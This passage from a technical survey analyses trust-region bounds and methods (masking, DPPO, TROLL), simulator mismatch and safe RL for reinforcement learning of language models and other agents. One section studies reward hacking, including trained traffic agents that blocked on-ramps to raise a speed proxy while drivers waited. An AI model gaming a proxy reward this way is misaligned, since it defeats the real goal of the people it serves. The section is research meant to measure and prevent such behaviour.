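If $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence in any context, Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound of $T(T-1)\delta$. For $T = 4{,}096$ tokens and $\delta = 0.0001$, the bound is 1,677, while the reward is at most 1.

Much of this looseness comes from adding total variation distances. For the last of the 4,096 tokens, the sum allows a distance of 29, although total variation cannot exceed 1. Li and colleagues add KL divergences instead, which is exact for sequences, and apply Pinsker's inequality once to the total. The distance for the last token is then at most

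$$\sqrt{(T-1)\delta/2} \approx 0.45.$$

Summing over all tokens gives a bound of $\tfrac43 T^{3/2}\delta$. The next table shows their results for 4,096 tokens and $\delta = 0.0001$.

| How the bound limits the shift in contexts | Further assumption | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Adds total variation distances | None | 1,677 |
| The same, capped at 1 | None | 113.8 |
| Adds KL divergences | None | 35.0 |
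| Uses the KL divergence of the whole response | That divergence is 0.01 | 8.2 |
| Uses total variation throughout | 0.005 per token, 0.05 for the whole response | 4.1 |

The last two rows need policies that agree almost everywhere. A KL divergence of 0.01 for the whole response averages about 0.0000024 per token, about one fortieth of the permitted maximum.

An error of 4.1 is too large to certify any realistic gain when rewards lie between 0 and 1, although Li and colleagues call the resulting guarantee non-vacuous. Their assumptions directly give a much tighter limit. If the whole-response distributions are within 0.05 in total variation, the expected reward cannot change by more than 0.05, which is about 1/80 of the error bound.

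Without further assumptions, the largest KL divergence would have to be under about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ for the $T^{3/2}$ bound to fall below 0.1. Certifying a gain of one percentage point would require a divergence one tenth as large.

Qi and colleagues give another bound for long responses. It subtracts $4\xi\bar D$ from the surrogate, where $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward and $\bar D$ is the expected sum of the total variation distances along a response. This penalty does not contain $T^2$, but the bound can never guarantee an improvement, because the surrogate is at most $2\xi\bar D$, half the penalty. This limit on the surrogate follows because the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ in a context is twice the total variation distance there.

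### Why an average cannot control the maximum

Most of these bounds depend on the largest divergence in any context. TRPO limits only the average divergence, which leaves rare states uncontrolled. Li and colleagues prove that no limit on the average can control the maximum. Suppose the generating policy reaches one context with probability $p$, the KL divergence there is 1, and the policies agree everywhere else. The expected total divergence of a response is then $p$, which can be arbitrarily small while the maximum stays at 1.

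The example shows that an average cannot be used to check the theorem's premise, but it does not show that the update is harmful. Both policies reach the context with probability $p$, so the expected reward changes by at most $p$. In general, Pinsker's inequality uses the expected total KL divergence to bound how far the expected reward can fall. If that divergence is 0.01, the expected reward can fall by at most about 0.07.

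The limits used in practice apply to the average KL divergence per token and are much looser. An average of 0.001 over 4,096 tokens adds up to about 4.1, and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound once the total reaches 2.

### Trust Region Masking

Li and colleagues' method removes whole responses from the update:

1. The generating software stores its next-token distribution at every position.
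2. The trainer computes its own distributions for the same text and the KL divergence at each position.
3. If any position exceeds a threshold, the response contributes nothing to the update.
4. The trainer averages the remaining gradients over the full batch, counting rejected responses as zeros.

They argue that PPO's clipping cannot do this. By design, PPO keeps the gradient of a token with a negative advantage and a ratio above the clipping range. If the ratio is 900 because the router picked a different expert, that gradient is hundreds of times too large. Ignoring only the affected token would avoid this gradient, but the policies would still differ in that context, so the theorem's premise would still not hold.

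They explain that their guarantee for masking has the same weakness. It requires the divergence to be within the threshold in every context the policies can reach. When this condition holds, no response exceeds the threshold, so the mask removes nothing. Otherwise the error bound no longer applies, and the masked surrogate can be far from the full one even if the mask rejects few responses, because those responses tend to have the largest ratios. Li and colleagues therefore see masking as a way to test the condition and to keep extreme gradients out of the update.

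As a diagnostic, they recommend checking that the trainer accepts more than 70% of responses. But a single rejected response disproves the condition, so a 70% acceptance rate cannot support the guarantee. The trainer also checks the policy before the gradient step, so the updated policy isn't checked until the next batch.

An alternative guarantee holds without the condition, but it subtracts the fraction of rejected responses from the certified gain, along with other terms. If the mask rejects 30% of responses, the masked surrogate must exceed 0.3 before the bound can certify any gain.

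Masking also penalizes long responses, because they have more tokens that could exceed the threshold. If one token in 10,000 exceeds it at random, the mask accepts about 95% of 512-token responses but only 66% of 4,096-token ones. Li and colleagues propose variants that use averages to reduce this bias, but their guarantees are weaker.

They tested masking on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems from the DAPO-Math collection. They evaluated it on AIME25, the 2025 papers of an American mathematics competition, with 32 responses per problem. They also tracked the gap between the average log-probabilities that the two programs gave to the same responses.

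With PPO clipping, the gap grew and the score worsened more than with importance ratios alone. Training was stable when either the largest KL divergence was limited to 0.05 or the average to 0.001. Looser limits of 0.1 and 0.002 failed separately but worked together. These learning curves show that masking can prevent a collapse, but they do not confirm the improvement theorem, because a KL threshold of 0.05 is more than 150,000 times the value at which the $T^{3/2}$ bound falls below 0.1.

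### Measuring the probability that moves

PPO's clipping rule depends on a token's probability ratio, which is a poor measure of how much probability has moved. Qi and colleagues compare a rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with a common one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The table assumes that each change is in the direction the advantage favours.

| | Rare token, 0.0001 to 0.01 | Common token, 0.99 to 0.80 |
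|---|---|---|
| Importance ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Probability moved | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| PPO with range 0.8 to 1.2 | Stops the gradient | Keeps the gradient |
| DPPO with limit 0.15 | Keeps the gradient | Stops the gradient |
| DPPO with limit 0.2 | Keeps the gradient | Keeps the gradient |

Their method, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), multiplies each token's term in the surrogate by a mask:

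$$M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat A_t(\rho_t - 1) > 0 \text{ and } D_t > \delta,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first condition holds when the token's probability has already risen and the advantage is positive, or has already fallen and the advantage is negative. The second holds when the divergence $D_t$ between the two next-token distributions exceeds the limit. Like PPO, DPPO never blocks a gradient that pushes the ratio back towards 1.

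Storing full distributions over a large vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version treats all tokens except the sampled one as a single alternative. The total variation distance is then $|\pi(a) - \mu(a)|$ for the sampled token $a$. This can underestimate the true distance because it misses shifts in probability among the other tokens. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

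Qi and colleagues first tested stability with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least sometimes. A stable algorithm should eventually score 100% on them. The two methods without a trust region collapsed as the mismatch grew. One was CISPO, which caps the importance ratios but keeps every token's gradient. DPPO reached nearly perfect scores, and its mismatch stayed small throughout.

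The choice of reference policy also mattered. Many systems recompute the old probabilities with the training software and limit how far the new policy moves from those, rather than from the probabilities used to generate the text. Training also collapsed with MiniRL, a PPO variant that does this, and with DPPO when Qi and colleagues changed it to do the same. These results agree with the theorem, which uses the distance from the policy that produced the data. Skipping the recomputation also cuts training costs by about 25%.

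The larger experiments used about 13,000 mathematics problems and five set-ups with Qwen3 models. Four set-ups used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and one used an 8-billion-parameter model without experts. The baselines were CISPO and GRPO with a wider upper clipping limit. DPPO learned faster and reached higher AIME scores in all five set-ups, while training with each baseline collapsed in at least one. With the mixture-of-experts base model, DPPO even beat baselines that used router replay, a technique that makes the trainer use the experts chosen during generation.

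These results are also learning curves, but Qi and colleagues report final scores from a test on general instructions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against a learned reward and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. The length-corrected win rate was 59.4% before training, 77.1% with GRPO and 80.9% with DPPO. Later versions of the model earned more reward but scored lower on AlpacaEval, a problem that limiting step size does not address.

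### Projecting each distribution back into the trust region

PPO and DPPO discard a token's gradient once the policy has moved too far. Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, instead replace the new distribution by the closest one within a KL limit of the old distribution. The solution is a weighted average of the two distributions' log-probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

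$$\pi_{\text{proj}} \propto \exp\left(\frac{\eta\ln\pi_{\text{old}} + \ln\pi_{\text{new}}}{\eta+1}\right).$$

A one-dimensional search finds the smallest $\eta \ge 0$ that meets the limit. Suppose there are only two tokens and an update raises one token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4. With a KL limit of 0.05, the projection lowers the 0.4 to about 0.21. The projected distribution depends smoothly on the network's output, so the token still contributes to the gradient. To save memory, the method stores at most 64 tokens per position. On average, 5 to 10 tokens hold 99.999% of the probability.

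The projection applies only during training, and the network's own output can remain outside the limit. Becker and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the output towards its projection, but the penalty does not enforce the limit on the deployed policy.

They trained Qwen3-8B on DAPO-Math and tested it on 1,024 problems held out from the same collection. They combined clipping and TROLL each with five ways of estimating advantages and weighting the updates.

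| Solved, held-out problems | Clipping | TROLL |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% |
| Dr.GRPO | 65.3% | 67.4% |
| PPO | 60.2% | 71.5% |
| GSPO | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 72.8% |

The gains were less consistent on seven other mathematics tests. The average rose from 50.8% to 59.1% with PPO but only from 54.1% to 55.1% with GRPO, and it fell slightly with Dr.GRPO. On programming tasks, TROLL improved success rates by 7 to 18 percentage points across Qwen3 models of different sizes.

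GSPO, which uses one average ratio for the whole response, collapsed completely with clipping. The collapse probably had more to do with the settings of that run than with clipping in general, because GSPO trained normally in other groups' experiments. Becker and colleagues tested only dense models, which have no experts, of up to 14 billion parameters, so their results do not show how well TROLL works when expert routing changes.

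### Other divergences and adaptive limits

In *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) place PPO and several successors in one family. Each method combines a divergence with a way of estimating it from the sampled token. The divergences have the form $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[f(\rho)]$, where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. Total variation uses $f(\rho) = \tfrac12|\rho-1|$, KL divergence uses $-\ln\rho$, and the chi-squared divergence uses $(\rho-1)^2$.

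The single-sample estimate is $f(\rho)$, which gives rules like PPO's clipping. The "atomic" estimate, $\mu(a)f(\rho)$, multiplies this by the token's old probability, so a large ratio on a rare token has little effect. DPPO uses the binary estimate, which treats all tokens other than the sampled one as a single alternative.

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and, separately, 25,000 programming problems. They tested each version on four benchmarks, with eight responses per problem.

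| Method | Divergence and estimate | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 8.2 | 28.3 |
| GRPO | Total variation, single-sample | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | KL, single-sample | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| DPPO | Total variation, binary | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| RIPO | Chi-squared, atomic | 40.5 | 57.2 |
| Best new combination | KL, atomic | 41.5 | 59.7 |

These results from another group support DPPO's advantage over GRPO, at least in mathematics, but they do not separate the effect of a limit's shape from the effect of its looseness. Cai and colleagues used the same threshold for all three estimates of a given divergence. Since $\mu(a)$ is at most 1, the atomic rule therefore always allows at least as much change as the single-sample rule. With the KL threshold of 0.22, the atomic rule lets a token's probability rise from 0.1 to 0.9 before clipping begins. Some of the gain may come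 from these larger updates, and tuning the threshold for each estimate would make the comparison fairer.

Their theorem extends the earlier guarantee of monotonic improvement to a wide class of divergences. It assumes that future rewards are discounted and limits the largest divergence in any state, whereas the algorithm clips individual sampled tokens. Without discounting, the theorem's penalty is infinite for any change in the policy.

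Jia and colleagues keep the ratio but vary the clipping range with the difficulty of the prompt. If $c$ of the $k$ responses to a prompt are correct, the upper clipping width is

$$\kappa(c) = \kappa_{\min} + (\kappa_{\max} - \kappa_{\min})\,\frac{k-c}{k-1}.$$

With eight responses and widths between 0.2 and 0.28, a lone correct response gets the maximum width of 0.28, while four correct responses get about 0.246 each. The idea comes from the closed-form solution of the KL-penalized update, which gives larger ratios to actions with larger advantages. A rare correct answer has a large advantage, and a fixed range would cut off its gradient too early.

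The main version applies this rule to GSPO's average ratio, the geometric mean over the response, with widths of 0.003 to 0.005. Even an average ratio of 1.005 over 3,000 tokens means that the whole response has become about 3 million times as likely.

On AIME24, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached a success rate of 17.9% with the method, compared with 16.2% with GSPO using a fixed range of the same maximum width. The average over six mathematics tests was only 0.2 percentage points higher than with GSPO (37.9% compared with 37.7%), and the AMC score was lower (53.4% compared with 55.3%). The main results come from one run per setting, but repeated runs with three random seeds confirmed the AIME24 gain. Like TRPO, the method replaces the theorem's maximum divergence with an average. It also assumes the same penalty coefficient for every prompt.

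### How much change stable training allows

Qi and colleagues also looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent a collapse. In a stability test, they took a method with no trust region and blocked only gradients that would further lower a token's probability after it had fallen by more than a set threshold. Training remained stable with a threshold of 0.5 but still collapsed with 0.8. At most 0.5% of updates exceeded the 0.5 threshold, so a small number of extreme updates seem to have caused the instability. Qi and colleagues suggest that penalizing tokens to which the model assigns high probability may damage what it has learned.

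This explains how methods can train stably with limits far looser than any the theorems certify. The next table shows how much probability can move at a single token under several limits.

| Limit | Probability that can move |
|---|---|
| $T^{3/2}$ bound, error below 0.1 for 4,096 tokens | 0.0004 |
| Trust Region Masking, KL threshold 0.05 | 0.16 |
| DPPO, total variation | 0.15 to 0.2 |
| Qi and colleagues' smallest successful restriction | 0.5 |
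| Cai and colleagues' best rule, token at probability 0.1 | 0.8 |

Only the rule in the first row limits the policy in every context. The other rules act on sampled tokens or responses, so updates to shared parameters can still move the policy past these values. The experiments are good evidence that such rules prevent collapse and often raise final scores, but they do not show that each update improves the policy. Small differences in the final scores are uncertain because each year's AIME has only 30 problems.

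A designer can test whether an update helped by running the old and new weights in the software that will serve users and comparing their scores on held-out problems. If each version answers 10,000 different problems and solves about half, the difference has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. This test could reliably detect a gain of two or three points, but most single updates probably change the score by much less.

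## When the evaluation environment differs from the training environment

Every guarantee so far assumes that the new policy runs in the environment that produced the data. In practice, it usually runs in a different one. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2022) lists sensor noise, action delays, friction and mass among the settings that can differ between a simulated robot and a real one.

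### The two-state example with an unreliable action

In the two-state example, the old policy goes right in 10% of episodes and then always goes up. The update mixes in a fraction $\alpha$ of the flawed proposal, which always goes right but then goes down half the time.

Training takes place in the original environment. At evaluation, however, going right fails with probability $\kappa$, and a failure ends the episode with a reward of 0. The old policy's return is then $0.91 - 0.1\kappa$, and the gain from the update is

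$$-0.81\alpha + (1-\kappa)(0.85\alpha - 0.45\alpha^2) = (0.04 - 0.85\kappa)\,\alpha - 0.45(1-\kappa)\,\alpha^2.$$

The best step in training was $\alpha \approx 0.044$.

| Failure probability $\kappa$ | Gain at $\alpha \approx 0.044$ | Steps that improve the return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.0009 | $\alpha$ below 0.089 |
| 2% | +0.0002 | $\alpha$ below 0.052 |
| 3% | −0.0002 | $\alpha$ below 0.033 |
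| 5% | −0.0010 | None |
| 10% | −0.0028 | None |

The step that is best in training lowers the return once $\kappa$ exceeds about 2.4%. A smaller step can still raise the return at 3%, but every step lowers it above about 4.7%.

A better proposal would tolerate more failures, but only up to a limit. The gain from mixing in a policy that always goes right and always goes up is $0.9\alpha(0.1-\kappa)$, which is negative for every $\alpha > 0$ once $\kappa$ exceeds 10%.

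### Why a tighter trust region need not help

For a step size $\alpha$, the surrogate predicts a gain of $0.04\alpha$. Policy-induced shift subtracts $0.45\alpha^2$, which becomes negligible relative to the predicted gain as $\alpha$ shrinks. The failing action also subtracts $0.85\kappa\alpha$, apart from a small quadratic correction. This loss shrinks at the same rate as the predicted gain, so if it exceeds the gain for one small step, it does so for all small steps.

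The performance difference identity also holds in the evaluation environment, but only with that environment's advantages and visitation frequencies. Training data give the slope of the surrogate in the training environment. If this slope is used for the evaluation environment, its error depends on how much the environments differ, not on the size of the step, so the error in the predicted improvement is linear in the step. Inaccurate advantages also cause a linear error. More training data can reduce that error, but cannot be used to estimate how often an action will fail in a different environment.

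A trust region still limits how much performance an update can lose in the evaluation environment. Let $D$ be the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state, and let $\varepsilon'$ be the old policy's largest absolute advantage in the evaluation environment. The new policy's expected advantage there is at least $-2\varepsilon' D$ in every state, so one update can lose at most $2\varepsilon' D/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is useful when the old policy already runs in the evaluation environment and works well there, but much less useful after thousands of updates in a simulator, because the final policy may be far from the first one even if every step was small.

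### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds how much one policy's return can change between two environments. Let $P$ be the transition function in training and $P'$ the one at evaluation. Both environments have the same starting states and the same rewards, which lie between $-R$ and $R$. If the total variation distance between $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ and $P'(\cdot \mid s,a)$ is at most $\epsilon$ for every state and action, then every policy $\pi$ satisfies

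$$|J'(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le \frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon,$$

where $J'$ is the return at evaluation.

The proof uses the same telescoping sum as the performance difference identity, but changes the environment instead of the policy. If we run $\pi$ in the evaluation environment and score each step by $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$, where $V^\pi$ is the value function from the training environment, the discounted scores add up to the run's return minus $V^\pi(s_0)$. Averaged over runs, this difference is $J'(\pi) - J(\pi)$.

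In the training environment, the average score in every state would be zero, because a state's value equals the expected reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. At evaluation, the next state comes from $P'$ instead of $P$, so

$$J'(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d'^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(P'(s'\mid s,a) - P(s'\mid s,a)\big)V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

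$d'^{\pi}$ is the visitation distribution in the evaluation environment. All values lie between $-R/(1-\gamma)$ and $R/(1-\gamma)$, so moving a fraction $\epsilon$ of the probability changes the expected next value by at most $2R\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ gives the lemma.

The exact formula also explains the example. When the action fails, the agent loses the value of the second state. This lowers the old policy's return by $0.1\kappa$ and the mixture's by $\kappa(0.1+0.9\alpha)(1-0.5\alpha)$. The mixture's loss is larger because it takes the action that can fail more frequently than the old policy does.

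### How much the lemma allows

*When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (Hossain, Basher and colleagues, 2026) uses the $2\gamma R/(1-\gamma)^2$ form for differences between training and deployment. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$, a 1% transition error gives a bound of 198. Returns here lie between −100 and 100, so no two can differ by more than 200. The bound therefore excludes almost nothing, and it is vacuous for errors above about 1.01%.

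In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, the same expression instead bounds how much worse the model's best policy can be than the true best policy. The error there is the summed absolute difference in probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance, so a 1% total variation error would give a bound of 396.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the source of the looseness. The usual proof allows a new fraction $\epsilon$ of the probability to go wrong at every step, and over a long run these fractions add up to more than 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two state distributions, which is at least $(1-\epsilon)^t$ after $t$ steps. For identical rewards between 0 and 1, this gives

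$$|J'(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}.$$

The next table compares the two bounds at $\gamma = 0.99$, where the largest possible difference is 100.

| Transition error $\epsilon$ | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 10% | 990 | 90.8 |

No smaller bound can hold for every environment, because the loss equals the bound in the following example. In training, a machine earns 1 at every step forever. At evaluation, it has a 1% chance at each step of breaking down permanently, after which it earns nothing. Its discounted return falls from 100 to 50.3.

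A small transition error can therefore do great harm if its consequences are permanent, and a tighter analysis of the gap will not change that. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that improvements should come from how one trains the simulator instead. Panaganti and Kalathil prove that a policy trained without regard to differences between the simulator and the real environment can do as badly as a random policy in the worst environment close to the simulator.

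### Comparing two policies in the same environment

The lemma bounds the change in one policy's return, but safe improvement depends on the difference between two policies' returns. One could apply the lemma to each policy separately and subtract both bounds from the gain measured in training. With a transition error of 0.1%, even Lobel and Parr's bound would subtract 18 from the gain, however small the update, so an update that left the policy unchanged would fail the test.

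The separate bounds on the two policies' returns are very crude because they assume the worst possible transitions for the new policy and the best possible for the old one. Both policies actually run under the same transitions, and much of the loss in return caused by the changed environment is common to both.

Suppose the designer of the two-state example knows only that $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 2%. At the best training step, the new policy earns at least 0.90815 and the old policy earns at most 0.91, so the separate comparison rejects the update. But the new policy is better for every $\kappa$ in that range. Even at 2%, where its return is lowest, the new policy earns 0.90815, while the old policy earns 0.908.

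*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* proposes choosing the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the baseline across all plausible environments. This joint comparison evaluates both policies in the same environment, so the baseline always scores zero against itself. When the policies are evaluated separately and the model is very uncertain, the baseline can fail the test against itself. The joint comparison is harder to compute because finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can solve every large problem efficiently.

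### What each kind of shift changes

An environment shift can change the transitions, the starting states, the observations or the rewards. The following table shows which terms of the performance difference identity change in each case. Its last column gives the largest possible change in one policy's return when $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards are between 0 and 1.

| What changes by 1% | Old policy's advantages | States visited | Largest change in return |
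|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the next state | Change | Change | 49.7 |
| Distribution of starting states | Stay the same | Change | 1 |
| Observations, misread at 1% of steps | Stay the same in the true states | Change | 50.3 |
| Reward, by 0.01 at every step | Change | Stay the same | 1 |

A change in starting states is relatively harmless because it happens only once per episode. It doesn't change the value of each state, so a policy whose expected advantage is zero or positive in every state is still an improvement. An update that makes some states worse may not be an improvement if more episodes start in those states. If a fraction $q$ of the example's episodes begin in the second state, the linear part of the gain becomes $(0.04 - 0.54q)\alpha$, and every step does harm once $q$ exceeds about 7.4%. Kakade and Langford's restart distribution can help prevent this by including such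 states in training.

Faulty observations change the policy that the agent effectively follows. The environment responds to actions as before, but the agent sometimes chooses them for the wrong state. Suppose the agent in the example has two buttons. One moves it left from the start state and up from the second state, and the other moves it right from the start state and down from the second. At evaluation, a faulty sensor sometimes reports the second state as the start state. The best policy in training is to go right and then up, but when the sensor fails, an agent following it presses the wrong button and goes down. If the sensor fails on more than about 9% of visits to the second state, this policy earns less than the old one.

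A trust region does not prevent this, because it compares the two policies on the same correct observations. The fault can also affect the two policies differently. The old policy rarely presses the wrong button, because it rarely goes right in the start state.

A change in rewards doesn't affect the agent's path through the environment, but it does change the value of its actions. If going left earns 0.95 at evaluation instead of 0.9, the gain from the flawed update is $-0.005\alpha - 0.45\alpha^2$, which is negative for every step size $\alpha > 0$.

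### Rewards that only approximate the goal

Designers often train on a proxy, a reward that is easier to measure than the real goal. A reward error of at most $\epsilon_R$ per step changes the return by at most $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, but a proxy can be badly wrong in unusual situations, so $\epsilon_R$ may be large. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which the goal was short commutes and the proxy was average speed. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved faster while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

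Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the proxy $\tilde r$ and the true reward $r$ have a positive correlation $c$ over the state-action pairs that a base policy $\pi_b$ visits. Let $\sigma_{\tilde r}$ and $\sigma_r$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards over those pairs. Returns here are averages per step, so $J$ includes a factor of $1-\gamma$. Their theorem states that

$$\frac{J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_b)}{\sigma_r} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{J_{\tilde r}(\pi) - J_{\tilde r}(\pi_b)}{\sigma_{\tilde r}} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

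The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's visit frequencies differ from the base policy's. It is the average of $(w-1)^2$ over the base policy's visits, where $w$ is the new policy's visit frequency for a state-action pair divided by the base policy's. The theorem assumes that the new policy visits only pairs that the base policy also visits.

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, $\tilde r - c\,r$, then has variance $1-c^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the visit frequencies can raise the average of this part by at most $\sqrt{(1-c^2)\chi^2}$. Any further rise in the proxy must come from a rise in the true reward.

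Let $g$ be the gain in the proxy, in standard deviations. The theorem guarantees an improvement only if $g$ exceeds $\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and $g$ can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The proxy gain must therefore be more than 60% of the largest gain possible for a given $\chi^2$ when the correlation $c$ is 0.8, and more than about 92% when $c$ is 0.4.

Smaller steps don't help here either. If the visit frequencies move only a tenth of the way towards those of the new policy, both $g$ and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ fall to a tenth of their full-step values, so the theorem certifies either every step in that direction or none.

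Limiting how much the policy's actions change in each state gives weaker protection than limiting how much the frequency of its visits to each state changes. In a simulated insulin task, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step but led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties based only on action differences fail to guarantee an improvement in the true reward. They used a second network to estimate the divergence between the two policies' visits and compared several penalties, with five training runs for each setting.

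| Median true reward | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty on visits prevented the collapse in all three tasks, but in pandemic control it closed only about a ninth of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. The table also uses the best penalty coefficient for each method, which a designer can't select this way without measuring the true reward.

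Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. In standard deviations of the true reward, their guaranteed gain is

$$c\,g - \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

With $c = 0.8$, $\chi^2 = 0.25$ and $g = 0.4$, the newer bound certifies a gain of 0.14, compared with 0.125 from the earlier theorem. But both bounds are zero at the same value of $g$, so the newer one does not certify any additional policies. Its advantage is that training can optimize the worst case directly. In five test environments, the resulting policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

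The newer bound has the same coverage gap. If the base policy never visits a state-action pair, the correlation does not constrain the reward there, and the worst case is arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues left trajectories with such pairs out of their worst-case scores and reported separately how often they occurred. The correlation is also generally unknown, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the correlation.

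### Safe policies for one patient, tested on others

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests whether policies trained under safety constraints stay safe in a changed environment. It introduces a diabetes simulator in which the agent recommends insulin doses and meals. Simulated patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how quickly they absorb it, and the agent cannot observe these traits.

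The researchers trained eight algorithms, including CPO and several Lagrangian methods, for three forms of diabetes and three age groups. They trained each policy on a single patient, then tested it on other patients without further training. The main measure was the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, with a target of at least 80%.

| Time in range | Training patient | Unseen patients | Change (points) |
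|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

Seven algorithms met the target on the training patients and missed it on the other patients. A separate risk index, which gives extra weight to dangerously low glucose, also went from acceptable to unacceptable for all seven. PCPO had already failed in training, so its result is weak evidence about transfer.

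The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Test episodes also lasted seven simulated days instead of one, so some of the drop may come from errors that build up over a longer run. Training on one patient is also a severe test, and policies trained on many patients might transfer better. The algorithms constrained a cost designed for training, while the table reports a clinical measure that correlates with it. The results are therefore strong evidence that clinical performance did not transfer, but only indirect evidence about whether the policies stayed within the formal cost limit.

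A gap between training and evaluation can have causes other than a changed environment. *SafeOR-Gym* reports such gaps for Lagrangian methods that reuse old data, and attributes them to a mismatch between the current policy and its estimates of the constraint.

### Filtering actions at test time

Kwon and colleagues then added a filter, or shield, between the policy and the patient. A learned model predicts glucose over the coming hours for each of the policy's most likely insulin doses, paired with every meal option. The filter lowers the probability of actions predicted to push glucose too low or too high. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, the filter blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates.

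The model adjusts its predictions to each patient using that patient's recent history. The filter therefore uses data from the evaluation environment, which was not available to the constraints during training.

| Effect of the filter | Change in time in range (points) | Algorithms at 80% or more, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | −0.2 to +8.1 | 1 and 6 |
| Type 2 with insulin pump | +2.0 to +14.2 | 1 and 6 |
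| Type 2 without pump | +0.7 to +11.8 | 1 and 5 |

The filter helped most algorithms and raised the number of combinations that met the target from 3 to 17 out of 24. The largest gains, of about 14 points, occurred only for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO in type 2 patients with a pump. The filter could not correct PCPO's poor results, because it only adjusts the probabilities that the policy outputs. In patients without a pump, the filter made glucose more variable for three algorithms, even though time in range improved.

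The filter has its own guarantee. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the model never overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL during the forecast. Then an action whose predicted glucose stays above 80 mg/dL keeps the true level above 70 mg/dL with at least that probability. This guarantee depends on the prediction model being accurate for the new patient, rather than on the policy. The model's average error was only 2.8 mg/dL on simulated data, but we can't tell from an average how often large overestimates occur. The guarantee also doesn't cover glucose levels between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where the filter doesn't check predictions because noise caused repeated unnecessary corrections.

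### When deployment changes the policy

Companies often compress a language model before deployment to reduce its running costs. The environment stays the same, but the deployed policy differs from the trained one. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of such changes on agents trained for simulated online shopping and household tasks, by adding noise to the models' internal signals, removing parts of the networks or reducing their numerical precision.

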